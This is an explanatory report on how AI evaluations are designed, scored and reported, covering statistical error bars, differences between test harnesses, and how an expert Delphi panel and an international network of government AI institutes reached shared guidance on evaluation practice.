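# Shared norms for AI evaluation: how they are agreed and whether they change what developers do

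## What makes an AI evaluation good, and why would its users need to agree on that?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or could be misused for. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and before they release it, governments use them to judge its risks, and customers choose between models partly on the published scores. No common rulebook covers how to run or report these tests. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Evaluators make choices at every step, and many of those choices can change the final score.

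### From purpose to published score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to settle an evaluation's purpose before they choose or run any test, because every later decision depends on it (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, finding out which of two language models would be the more useful assistant to a group of scientists calls for a different test from finding out whether one of them could help a criminal break into a computer.

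An evaluator cannot measure usefulness to scientists directly, so they have to choose a construct, the ability or property that the evaluation sets out to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Here the construct might be the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. That is narrower than usefulness to scientists, who also plan experiments and read instruments, so a careful evaluator writes down what the construct leaves out.

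The next step is to choose a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A common choice for this construct is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The terminology is not settled. The Network calls a single set of test tasks an "evaluation", and notes that others call it a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

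Construct validity concerns how well the benchmark stands in for the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing under test. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is little evidence of how a model would cope with large numbers. The science benchmark has a similar weakness, because it offers four possible answers to each question and working scientists seldom have a list of answers to choose from.

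An evaluator also has to ask whether the model has seen the questions before. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can make a test measure memory instead of ability. Any public benchmark runs this risk. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators keep part of each test set private and compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. NIST has gone further with a programme that tests models on blind data, which *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, from PYMNTS, describes as a way to keep models from seeing the questions in advance. Keeping questions secret does not prevent every form of coaching, because a developer can still train a model on material that closely resembles a known test without copying its questions.

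The evaluator then has to draw out the model's best performance, for example with better prompts, more attempts or access to tools. This is called elicitation, and a capable model can look weak without enough of it. Tuning too much on the test questions themselves makes a model look stronger than it would be on fresh ones, so the Network tells evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. Evaluators have no standard way to put even a simple question to a model. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI compared four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond and found that the instructions are worded differently in each. The packages' default settings for randomness in the model's answers ("temperature") range from 0 to 1.

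Even multiple-choice questions can be hard to score, because a model often replies in sentences and a program has to find the chosen letter in them. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a study of the software that tests AI agents, describes a hedged answer to a GPQA question that two packages mark wrong and a third would probably mark right. Scoring code can also contain errors. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) describes a widely used package that relied on the "unknown" answers to a test of social bias always being in certain positions. When users ran it on a dataset with a different answer pattern, it silently misclassified more than 8,000 answers. If questions have no single right answer, evaluators often use a second language model as the judge, and they then need to check a sample of its verdicts against human ones.

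The last step is to publish the result. Developers usually do this in a model report, also called a model card or system card, which accompanies a new model. Readers need more than a score to interpret a result. ISED proposes that any report on an evaluation include at least the intent and method of the test, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and other limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

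### When is a gap between two scores real?

Some of the difference between two scores comes from luck in which questions the benchmark happens to contain. The following numbers are illustrative. Model A answers 60% of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 66%. If the 200 questions are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, another draw would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between draws. For questions marked simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

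√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. That comes to about 3.5 points for model A and 3.3 for model B.

The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 4.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed six-point gap, so it runs from about 3 points in A's favour to 15 points in B's. The data therefore don't rule out that A is the better model. With 2,000 questions and the same two percentages, the interval would run from about 3 to 9 points in B's favour, and B's lead would be hard to dismiss. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only "60%" and "66%" and omits the number of questions.

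Since both models answered the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question. If they tend to fail on the same ones, some of the chance variation cancels out, which makes the estimate of the gap more precise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the standard error of the gap in the example drops to about 3.4 points, though the confidence interval still just includes zero. This calculation requires the results for each question, or at least the correlation, and Miller recommends that developers publish such paired statistics.

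Epoch AI found a real example of almost the same size when it ran one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. A six-point gap like this might decide a purchase if it appeared between two models, but on 198 questions it was not statistically significant.

The right error bar also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because it also depends on which questions happened to be picked, so two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. When a reading test asks several questions about each passage, the answers are not independent, and the error bar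 has to allow for that too. Miller found that doing so tripled the standard error on one such test.

These are textbook statistics, but much of the field doesn't use them. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The tools are part of the reason, since only 22.8% of the test packages examined in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* support any measure of uncertainty.

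### The same benchmark in different software

A standard error accounts for chance in sampling, but it does not show whether two evaluators ran different tests under the same name. The software that puts a benchmark's questions to a model and grades the replies is called a harness, and more than two dozen exist. The best-known case of disagreement between them concerns LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Users of a public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA's scores were far below those in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, investigated and reported in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* that the largest LLaMA model scored 63.7% with one harness, 63.6% with the benchmark's original code and 48.8% with the harness behind the leaderboard.

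All three implementations used the same questions, and their prompts differed only in small details, such as whether the word "Choices" appeared before the options. They differed more in how they scored answers. The original code took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. The second harness gave the point only if the model produced the right letter as its next piece of text. The leaderboard's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and wording.

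No fixed correction converts one of these scores into another. Compared with the second harness, the leaderboard's harness scored the largest LLaMA model 15 points lower but an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, about 8 points higher. Falcon-40B ranked above the largest LLaMA model on the leaderboard's harness but below it on the other two. The maintainers of the leaderboard's harness later rewrote its MMLU code to match the original.

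IBM Research, in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, cites the LLaMA case and says that, in general, the results of nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points. Newer measurements support that figure. In a comparison limited to one small open model, *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) used three popular harnesses with the same nominal settings. The model's scores spanned 21.7 points on a test of truthfulness and 22.7 on a test of social bias. The paper attributes these gaps to the harnesses again scoring different things, rather than to noise.

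Epoch AI reports that developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond match independent runs, and that prompt wording now matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests of this kind. Test setup matters more for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to finish a task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Six leading models of the time scored within 4.9 points of each other when they all ran in the same software. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% in a different package, a change almost twice as large as the spread between the six models.

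Zhang and colleagues would let evaluators use any harness that fits their purpose, provided they describe it. They ask that comparisons between models either hold the harness fixed or vary it systematically. Requiring everyone to use the same harness would suit a ranking, but a single harness may favour some models over others, and it can understate what a model does in the product customers use.

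### Who relies on the results

Four groups have a stake in what counts as a good evaluation. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need tests they can repeat often during training to see whether a change has helped. They also need evidence that a model is safe to release and results that will impress customers. The need to impress customers conflicts with the other two. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists companies' conflict of interest in assessing their own models among the field's main problems. For the same reason, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared database of results, records whether the developer or an independent party produced each score.

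Third-party evaluators and auditors test models they did not build. They need enough access to test a model properly, and they need others to trust their findings. Many have little money, so a norm that requires thousands of extra test runs is harder for them to afford than for a large company.

Regulators and government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), need evidence about AI capabilities and risks that can support decisions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns that without well-designed evaluations, governments may rely on incomplete or selectively reported information. Academics and civil society groups mostly work outside the AI companies and want the data, code and methods they need to repeat a test and find its faults.

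David Manheim, a researcher who helped lead a 2026 effort to measure expert agreement on evaluation practice, argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that no single evaluation can serve all these needs. He gives two reasons. A developer that uses a test to improve a model has in effect trained the model for that test, and can no longer use it to show that the ability is real. An auditor may have to keep a test secret so that developers cannot prepare for it, and the public then cannot inspect the method. Better technique will not remove either conflict, but the groups can still agree on how to choose between the competing needs and what to tell the reader about the choice. ISED suggests one such arrangement for sensitive tests, in which the public gets a general description, while trusted bodies and the developer that has to fix the fault get fuller detail.

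ISED cautions that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage companies to game them or hold back new methods. Still, a buyer or regulator comparing two model reports today has to work out which harness each developer used, how many questions it asked and how hard it tried to elicit good answers, and the reports often do not contain enough information to do so.

### Norms, standards, promises and laws

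People in this field use "standard" for several things that bind a developer to very different degrees. Publishing a margin of error with every score, for example, is a shared norm if most competent evaluators accept that they ought to do it. The governments in the international network have roughly reached that point. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists uncertainty estimates among the matters on which members agree. A reporting standard, such as the STREAM checklist for evaluations of dangerous misuse, turns such norms into a list of what an evaluator must disclose so that others can judge the work. A formal standard comes from a recognised standards body after a set procedure, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing one for evaluating language models.

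None of these alone obliges a company to do anything. A developer that publicly promises to include margins of error in its model reports has made a voluntary commitment, and breaking it may damage the developer's reputation. A legal duty exists only where a law requires the practice and an authority can enforce it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts this with the United States, which has relied mainly on voluntary frameworks. The categories can overlap. A law that refers to the "state of the art" gives legal weight to whatever practice experts come to accept. The EU's code of practice, which companies may choose to sign, already asks for evaluations that are valid and reproducible.

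Surveys of experts and the guidance published by developers, outside evaluators, governments and researchers can help show whether these groups agree on what a competent evaluation must contain. Only evidence of what developers do, including audits of the results they publish, can show whether agreement changes their conduct. Manheim believes that most of the better practices already have support in principle and that the remaining work is to get people to adopt them.

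## How has agreement on evaluation practice been measured?

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports that the 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. 98% of respondents supported several of the statements, including calls for companies to assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it.

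The 41 experts who did not reply might have held different views. Even if all of them disagreed with a statement that 50 respondents supported, 50 of the 92 experts on the original list, or 54%, would still support it. The most popular statements therefore had majority support on that list, although the near-unanimity among respondents could reflect who chose to answer.

The survey is less informative about what a competent evaluation contains. Two experts can agree that a company should test for dangerous capabilities and still disagree about how many questions to ask, how much effort to put into elicitation and what to publish. Respondents also answered only once, without seeing each other's reasons.

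Evals Consensus put more specific practices to a larger group. David Manheim helped lead the project as its head of methodology, according to the show notes of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. The project first reviewed the literature to find out what researchers and official bodies recommend. It then surveyed experts in several rounds (a Delphi study) to find out which of those recommendations different groups would accept.

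### From 748 papers to 32 practices

The review is an appendix to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to present evaluation results. The team preregistered the review, meaning it publicly filed its plan before starting. It gathered 748 candidate papers. In June 2025, it found 612 by searching titles on a large preprint server and took the top 50 results from Google Scholar. Elicit, an AI research tool, supplied another 50, experts suggested 27, and 9 came from the citations in papers already found.

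A first screening of titles and some abstracts left 103 papers. The reviewers read these in full and removed 48, half of them because they dealt with a single type of model or method and offered no wider lesson, and ten because they dated from before 2020. They then removed three duplicates, which left 52 papers.

All 36 papers that came from experts and citations passed the first screening. They were less than 5% of the candidates but 35% of the papers that remained. Experts can be expected to suggest relevant papers, so this isn't a fault in itself, but it means that a small circle had a large influence on the pool. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their supplementary searches may favour well-known work. The final 52 papers include earlier work by Reuel and by Manheim, who both co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*. Half of the 52 came from the United States.

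From these papers the team extracted 730 recommendations, a category it defined broadly enough to include warnings and descriptions of common failures. Two reviewers labelled each one by type, by the stage of evaluation it concerned and by its purpose, and a third settled disagreements. The team measured how well the two reviewers agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

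Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. When the reviewers labeled recommendations as being about evaluations, audits, governance or something else, they chose the same label 96.7% of the time. But 82% of the recommendations concerned evaluations, so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have matched about 69% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.967 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686), or about 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The kappas for the other single-label categories were 0.865 and 0.870.

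Those are high values for a task that involves so much judgment, and the instructions to the reviewers may explain part of them. The methods section describes the two reviewers as working independently. The codebook, however, told reviewers to flag "current codings" that seemed incorrect, and not to flag a label merely because another was also reasonable. If the second reviewer started from labels that already existed, the two would agree more often than two people who each began with a blank sheet. (GPT-5.2 wrote the first draft of the codebook, which Manheim then corrected and substantially edited.)

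The recommendations focus heavily on disclosure. About 44% concerned reporting and transparency, and 78% aimed at least partly at transparency or accountability. Only 2% dealt with the tools and logging needed to run a test, and only 7 of the 730 were mainly about prompting and elicitation. Reuel and colleagues infer that writers on AI evaluation attribute its weaknesses to poor disclosure rather than poor practice. They left out the testing of AI agents because they considered it too new to have settled methods, but they expect most of the recommendations to apply to it.

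Thirteen of the papers proposed frameworks, and seven of those set out the stages or requirements of an evaluation. The team compared the seven and drew up 11 categories. After comments from experts, it merged these into five: design, preparation, running the test, maintenance, and publication. It listed 32 practices under the five categories and divided the practices into 109 sub-items.

A review like this shows what authors recommend, but not whether the people who would have to follow the advice accept it, because a practice may appear in many papers that all come from the same part of the field. For example, one of the codebook's examples of a firm requirement in the literature is that developers publish a verifiable preregistration of an evaluation, but that idea failed when the project put it to its panel.

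### What the panel accepted

In a Delphi study, the organisers ask experts to rate a list of items independently, usually with reasons. They then send everyone a summary of the ratings and comments and ask them to rate the items again. Experts can change their minds in response to an argument without backing down in front of colleagues. The organisers normally decide in advance what share of favourable ratings an item needs to count as agreed, which is called the consensus threshold.

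The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* carried the project's call for input from people in governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. The study had 121 participants, sorted into four groups, and ran for two rounds. Participants reached consensus on 27 of the 32 practices and 73 of the 109 sub-items.

Those two results amount to 84% of the practices but only 67% of the sub-items, so agreement fell as the wording became more specific. For example, the practice "Perform and report statistical analyses" passed. Its sub-items include justifying the number of questions and runs, allowing for the false positives that arise from making many comparisons, and explaining the assumptions behind the calculations. A person could easily support the general practice and still think that a formal sample-size calculation is too much to ask of a small academic team.

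The five failed practices cannot account for most of the gap either. Each practice on the list has 3.4 sub-items on average, so five would have about 17. Even if all of those had failed, roughly 19 of the 36 failed sub-items would fall under practices that the panel accepted. Anyone who reports that experts agree on 27 practices should therefore add that they often did not agree on the details.

### How the thresholds work

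The project used two thresholds: support of at least 50% in every group, and support above 70% in at least two groups. Both count groups separately, which prevents the largest group from deciding the result. If a panel had 70 academics and 17 people in each of three other groups, the academics alone could form a simple majority.

The figures alone don't show whether a practice must meet both thresholds or at least one, and the choice makes a big difference. The vote shares in this table are invented, and the averages assume four groups of equal size.

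| Pattern of support | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Average | 50% in every group? | Above 70% in two groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong everywhere | 90% | 85% | 75% | 70% | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| One group opposed | 95% | 92% | 88% | 45% | 80% | No | Yes |
| Mild everywhere | 68% | 66% | 64% | 62% | 65% | Yes | No |
| Two groups keen, two divided | 72% | 71% | 51% | 50% | 61% | Yes | Yes |

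If practices must meet both thresholds, the one with strong support in every group passes, as does the one that left two groups divided. The practice that one group opposed fails despite average support of 80%, so the floor gives each group something close to a veto. If meeting either threshold is enough, all four practices pass, and "consensus" would include the one that most of group D rejected.

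Many Delphi studies use a single threshold of 75% or 80% for the whole panel. *Development of the ChatGPT, Generative Artificial Intelligence and Natural Large Language Models* (2023), a protocol for reporting guidelines on the use of ChatGPT and similar models in research, uses 80%. Items that reach that threshold go to a meeting, and a core team decides what to do with borderline ones. Applied to the invented votes, a 75% threshold would accept the practice that group D opposed and reject the one that left two groups divided, while the two Evals Consensus thresholds together do the reverse.

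The Evals Consensus thresholds therefore allow less opposition within a group than the usual thresholds do, but require less support overall. With four groups of equal size, a practice could meet both thresholds with just over 60% of the panel in favour. If the two most supportive groups were small, that figure could be closer to 50%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defined consensus differently. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts answered some questions on five-point scales, such as "not at all" to "extremely" vulnerable. The study counted a consensus only if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it.

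The risk study's criteria measure how tightly answers cluster, so a practice can meet them even when most experts are indifferent to it. If 70% of experts neither agree nor disagree with a practice, 15% agree and 15% disagree, their answers meet both criteria, though only 15% support the practice. If 55% agree and 45% strongly agree, everyone supports the practice and it easily passes the Evals Consensus thresholds, but it fails the risk study's criteria because too few answers fall on the median. It therefore makes no sense to rank the two studies by whose percentages are higher. For questions answered on a continuous scale, the risk study set no threshold and reported averages and the full spread of answers, so readers can judge the strength of agreement for themselves.

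The groups were also small enough that a slightly different panel could have moved practices near a threshold to the other side of it. If the 121 participants were evenly divided, each group had about 30 members, and one vote changed its result by more than three percentage points. In a group of 30, 21 votes in favour is exactly 70%, so a practice needed 22 to score "above 70%".

### The five practices that failed

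If a practice had to meet both thresholds, it could fail because one group opposed it or because all four groups gave it only lukewarm support, so failure does not mean that most participants rejected it. Better wording might win over lukewarm participants but probably won't satisfy a group whose interests are at stake. The wording of the practices, as listed while the study was running, suggests where the objections may lie.

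**Preregistered design.** Under this item on the list, the people who build an evaluation would first file a public plan stating what the test will measure, how they will choose the tasks and what access to the model they will have. This is meant to stop them from trying several versions of a test, keeping the one with the most striking result and inventing a justification afterwards. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step guide to planning evaluations that draws partly on psychology and software testing, requires preregistration, and Evals Consensus preregistered its own work. But evaluators often discover that a task is ambiguous only after they have written it and watched a model attempt it, so a plan filed before then may be out of date within weeks.

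**Externally verifiable checks before a run** come later, when the test exists but nobody has used it. The evaluator would publicly register hypotheses, methods and the rules for interpreting results, and would state which deviations from the plan are acceptable. That would prevent a developer from choosing the pass mark for a safety test after seeing the score. But it would heavily burden a developer that runs the same tests many times during training, and a government institute testing for weapons-related knowledge may not want to register its methods in public. The practice also combines two demands, so someone may think every evaluator should write an analysis plan but see no need for outsiders to verify it.

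**Data splits and holdouts.** A holdout is a set of questions that evaluators keep aside so that nobody can tune a model or a prompt on them. The panel's failure to agree here is surprising, because both the international network of government institutes and Canada's innovation ministry already recommend versions of the practice. The list also asked evaluators only to explain how they had divided their data and controlled revisions to it, without requiring a holdout. One possible reason is that many evaluations have no pool of questions to divide, such as when an expert spends two days trying to make a model misbehave or a team gives an agent one very long task.

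**Piloting with baselines.** A pilot is a small trial run that exposes broken questions and scoring errors. A baseline is a score to compare the result with, such as the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test or the score of human experts. Even an expensive human baseline can be hard to interpret, and Manheim asks whether the test-takers were specialists or undergraduates and whether they had enough time. The list combined pilots and baselines in one practice, although a pilot can be cheap and a good human baseline very expensive. An evaluator with little money might therefore support pilots but vote against the practice because it seems to require recruiting dozens of scientists.

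With a task summary, evaluators would describe the tasks and commit to what they will report before anyone uses the evaluation. An evaluator who has promised to publish five results can't quietly drop the two that look bad. But describing the tasks early also helps a developer prepare its model for the test, which is the reason Manheim gives for keeping some audit tests secret.

These possible objections are inferred from the nature of each practice, and participants may have had others. All five practices that failed concern work done before the official run, including four of the eight that the list places between a test's design and its execution. All 12 practices that concern the run itself, later upkeep and publication passed. The panel agreed more readily that evaluators should describe what they did than that they should make commitments beforehand.

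Describing an evaluation fully afterwards cannot replace committing to a plan beforehand. If a developer tries 20 combinations of prompt and software and publishes complete details of only the one that scored best, a reader could reproduce the result exactly without knowing that the other 19 existed. The accepted practices offer some protection, since one of the statistical sub-items covers flexible choices in the analysis, but this protection depends on the developer's honesty in a way that a dated public record does not.

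Some of the disagreement may also come from how the practices are worded. The list includes safeguards for human participants "where relevant" and standards on comparing models "if relevant". Evaluators who can't supply a replication package may explain why. All of these practices passed, and none of the five that failed has a similar qualification. This is weak evidence, because most of the practices that passed had no qualification either. But *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists the "loss of conditional nuance" among the common faults of consensus studies, and proposes four grades of agreement, one of them for practices that experts support only under certain conditions. A conditional wording such as "Use a holdout if you will tune anything on the test" might have won more votes than the general version did.

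### What the votes can show

The strength of the result depends first on who took part. The project invited a wide range of stakeholders, and AI Evaluation Digest told its readers that they could propose themselves. People who read a newsletter about AI evaluation and volunteer to rate 32 practices probably care more about careful testing than the average engineer at an AI company does. Counting the groups separately stops one group from outweighing the others, but the volunteers in each group may still not be typical of it. The result also excludes any company whose staff declined to take part. If those companies have the weakest testing, the study will overstate how much the industry agrees.

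Other Delphi panels have the same problem. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026) sought agreement on how to test AI-assisted robots that remove blood clots. All participants completed every step, but the paper still describes the panel as small and unlikely to represent all stakeholders, because many experts may not have heard of the project or had time for it. It adds that participants may have understood the questions differently, which is also a risk for Evals Consensus because some of its practices combine several elements.

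Keeping participants matters because dropout can raise measured agreement even when nobody changes their mind. In a group of 30 where 18 people support a practice and 12 oppose it, support is 60%. If six of the opponents skip the next round, support rises to 18 out of 24, or 75%, and the practice passes the 70% threshold. Readers can detect this only if the organisers publish the number of participants in each group and each round.

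People may also change their ratings for poor reasons. A second round is meant to let good arguments spread, but *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which considers Delphi studies as a way to grade companies' safety policies, warns that participants may move towards the views of "leading" experts instead of the best arguments. Anonymity helps, and the study of AI risk removed names from the comments it passed on. But it also passed on charts of how everyone had voted, and a person who sees that 85% disagree with them may give way without being persuaded. Holding two rounds instead of three or four gives people fewer chances to give way like this, but it also gives a minority less time to make its case.

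Very high agreement is therefore a reason to check how the panel reached it. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), a panel that began with 60 experts spent four rounds on how to test AI for surgery, and agreement on the list of best practices exceeded 90% for every problem it covered. But the panel itself had started collecting those practices in the third round, and people tend to approve of a list they helped to write. Evals Consensus took its candidates from published papers, which makes its result less circular. The result still isn't completely independent, because experts in the field suggested 27 of the candidate papers and commented on the list before the vote, and some of them may have voted too.

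An individual's vote does not bind their employer. A researcher at an AI company may believe that developers should publish a replication package, even if the company's lawyers and product managers would never allow it. The researcher's vote is good evidence of professional opinion, but much weaker evidence of what the company would sign, and little evidence of what it will do when a release date is close.

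A Delphi study measures opinion about a practice, not whether the practice works. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) used a Delphi process, with five workshops and nine surveys before the final vote, to choose measures for AI systems that analyse images. It notes that medicine uses Delphi studies especially where evidence is "limited, conflicting, or absent". Expert agreement is a sensible guide in that situation, but it does not supply the missing evidence. To learn whether pilots improve evaluations, someone would have to count the faulty questions in tests that had a pilot and in similar tests that didn't.

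The same caution applies to the practices that failed the vote. The reason to use holdouts is that tuning on the test questions inflates scores, which is true however people vote. But because holdouts failed, a body that wants to require them can't yet claim that the whole field supports it.

### A minimum or the lowest common denominator?

The panel's results give some support to the common criticism that consensus processes keep only what nobody objects to. If a practice had to meet both thresholds, any group could block it by withholding majority support, and developers have an interest in blocking the practices that would constrain them most. Most of the practices the panel left out were early public commitments, which are among the few measures that can stop an evaluator from selecting flattering results. A company could follow all 27 accepted practices and still decide, after running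 its tests, which of those tests to treat as important.

Evals Consensus replies that its list of widely accepted practices is a minimum, and that evaluators who depart from it should explain why. On this view, the list is useful because it shifts the burden of proof. If a model report gave no margin of error, the developer would have to explain the omission, and readers would no longer have to argue that one was needed.

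The accepted practices are also more demanding than the phrase "lowest common denominator" suggests. They include measuring uncertainty, checking for contamination and providing what others need to repeat the test. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistics to compare results, and the audit in *Evaluation Cards* found that most published results omit even basic settings. Most evaluators fail to meet this minimum, so adopting it would improve the field.

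The reply is weaker for the practices that didn't make the list. A developer that omits error bars should explain why to its readers, but one that chose its pass mark after seeing the results would not be departing from the list. Companies may also treat the minimum as a complete standard and stop doing more careful work because it isn't on the list.

A partial solution would be for evaluators to report whether they had preregistered a test, used a holdout or run a pilot, without being required to do any of these. Those who object to the cost or the loss of secrecy would have less reason to oppose a one-line disclosure, and readers could give more weight to results that came with an early commitment. The panel accepted many other reporting practices, so it might well accept this one, but the project would have to hold a vote to find out.

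## How do governments and standards bodies write shared guidance?

Governments and standards bodies issue guidance in an institution's name, unlike the Evals Consensus panel, whose members voted as individuals and whose result no institution had to adopt. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes two main ways they do this. An agency can issue a voluntary guideline on its own authority, while a formal standard, such as an ISO standard, needs consensus among participants. Guidelines can appear sooner, but the agency that writes one decides which objections to accept.

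### From San Diego to Seoul

The US institute that is now CAISI founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

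CAISI hosted the San Diego talks alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, so that the institutes could meet companies and other technical organisations. On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions from the talks. UK AISI says the areas of consensus came from the Network's members and the open questions from their discussions with industry. The governments therefore seem to have decided what counted as agreed, although companies helped to set the agenda.

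The Network published the list without a voting rule or a record of objections, so nobody outside it can tell whether all ten members backed each item or some merely let it pass. Evals Consensus, by contrast, published the level of support that a practice needed. The Network's members also described the result differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and limits it to automated evaluations, while the UK presented the same list as a consensus on AI evaluations in general.

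Individual institutes then wrote about some of the open questions under their own names, so one member could argue for a position without committing the other nine. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more testing of finished applications, because that is where users meet AI. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to decide first which decision a test will inform, then run light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Canada's post covered what evaluators should disclose. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists these three posts but none on the other two questions: how flexible report templates should be, and whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm.

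The UK led the work of turning the February list into fuller guidance. The Network completed it around a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, which was held alongside another AI research conference and attended by industry leaders and civil society organisations. The text is non-binding advice for third-party evaluators. As far as the published accounts show, the Network never released a draft for public comment.

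The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could build on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated benchmarks, and it refers readers to that draft at almost every stage from setting objectives to writing code. NIST had already said in February that the emerging consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including the draft. Because one member supplied so much of the starting material, agreement among the ten members is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same answer independently. But evaluators benefit from not having to choose between two conflicting sets of official advice.

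The Network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, defining it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before work on the model begins. A government institute can do this without revealing its methods to anyone. The version that failed to win the expert panel's support was public filing, so the two positions don't necessarily conflict.

### What the new name left out

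*Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the change as part of a trend, since the British and American institutes had both dropped the word from their names earlier in 2025. The UK government said the Network's new name reflected its evolving priorities and the pace of the technology, and its AI minister called trust the foundation of progress. NIST says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

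The July guidance is narrow. It covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks, most of which measure capability. It does not cover how to build a new test or how to interpret results. It also excludes attempts to break through a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Anyone deciding whether a model is dangerous would want evidence from these three kinds of evaluation. For example, a high score on chemistry questions shows that a model knows chemistry, but not whether its safeguards would stop it from helping a poisoner or whether its help would be of any use to the poisoner.

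The Network says it started with automated tests because new third-party evaluators will probably run those first. It says it may cover the excluded areas later, and its next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Governments with different policies can also agree on measurement, since they need to know whether a score is sound whether they want strict rules or rapid adoption. But this kind of guidance leaves each government to decide alone which dangers a developer must test for and what result should stop a release.

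### Running the same tests

The members have also tested models together, which can reveal differences in method that discussing principles would not. Singapore AISI says that in the first exercise, in November 2024, the members documented how they had tested a model, compared approaches and discussed how the differences had affected the results. They also ran the model in two software packages, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect, to learn how to make such tools work together.

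The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) records that Singapore, Japan and the UK led it. The February list a year later included a recommendation that evaluators consider languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

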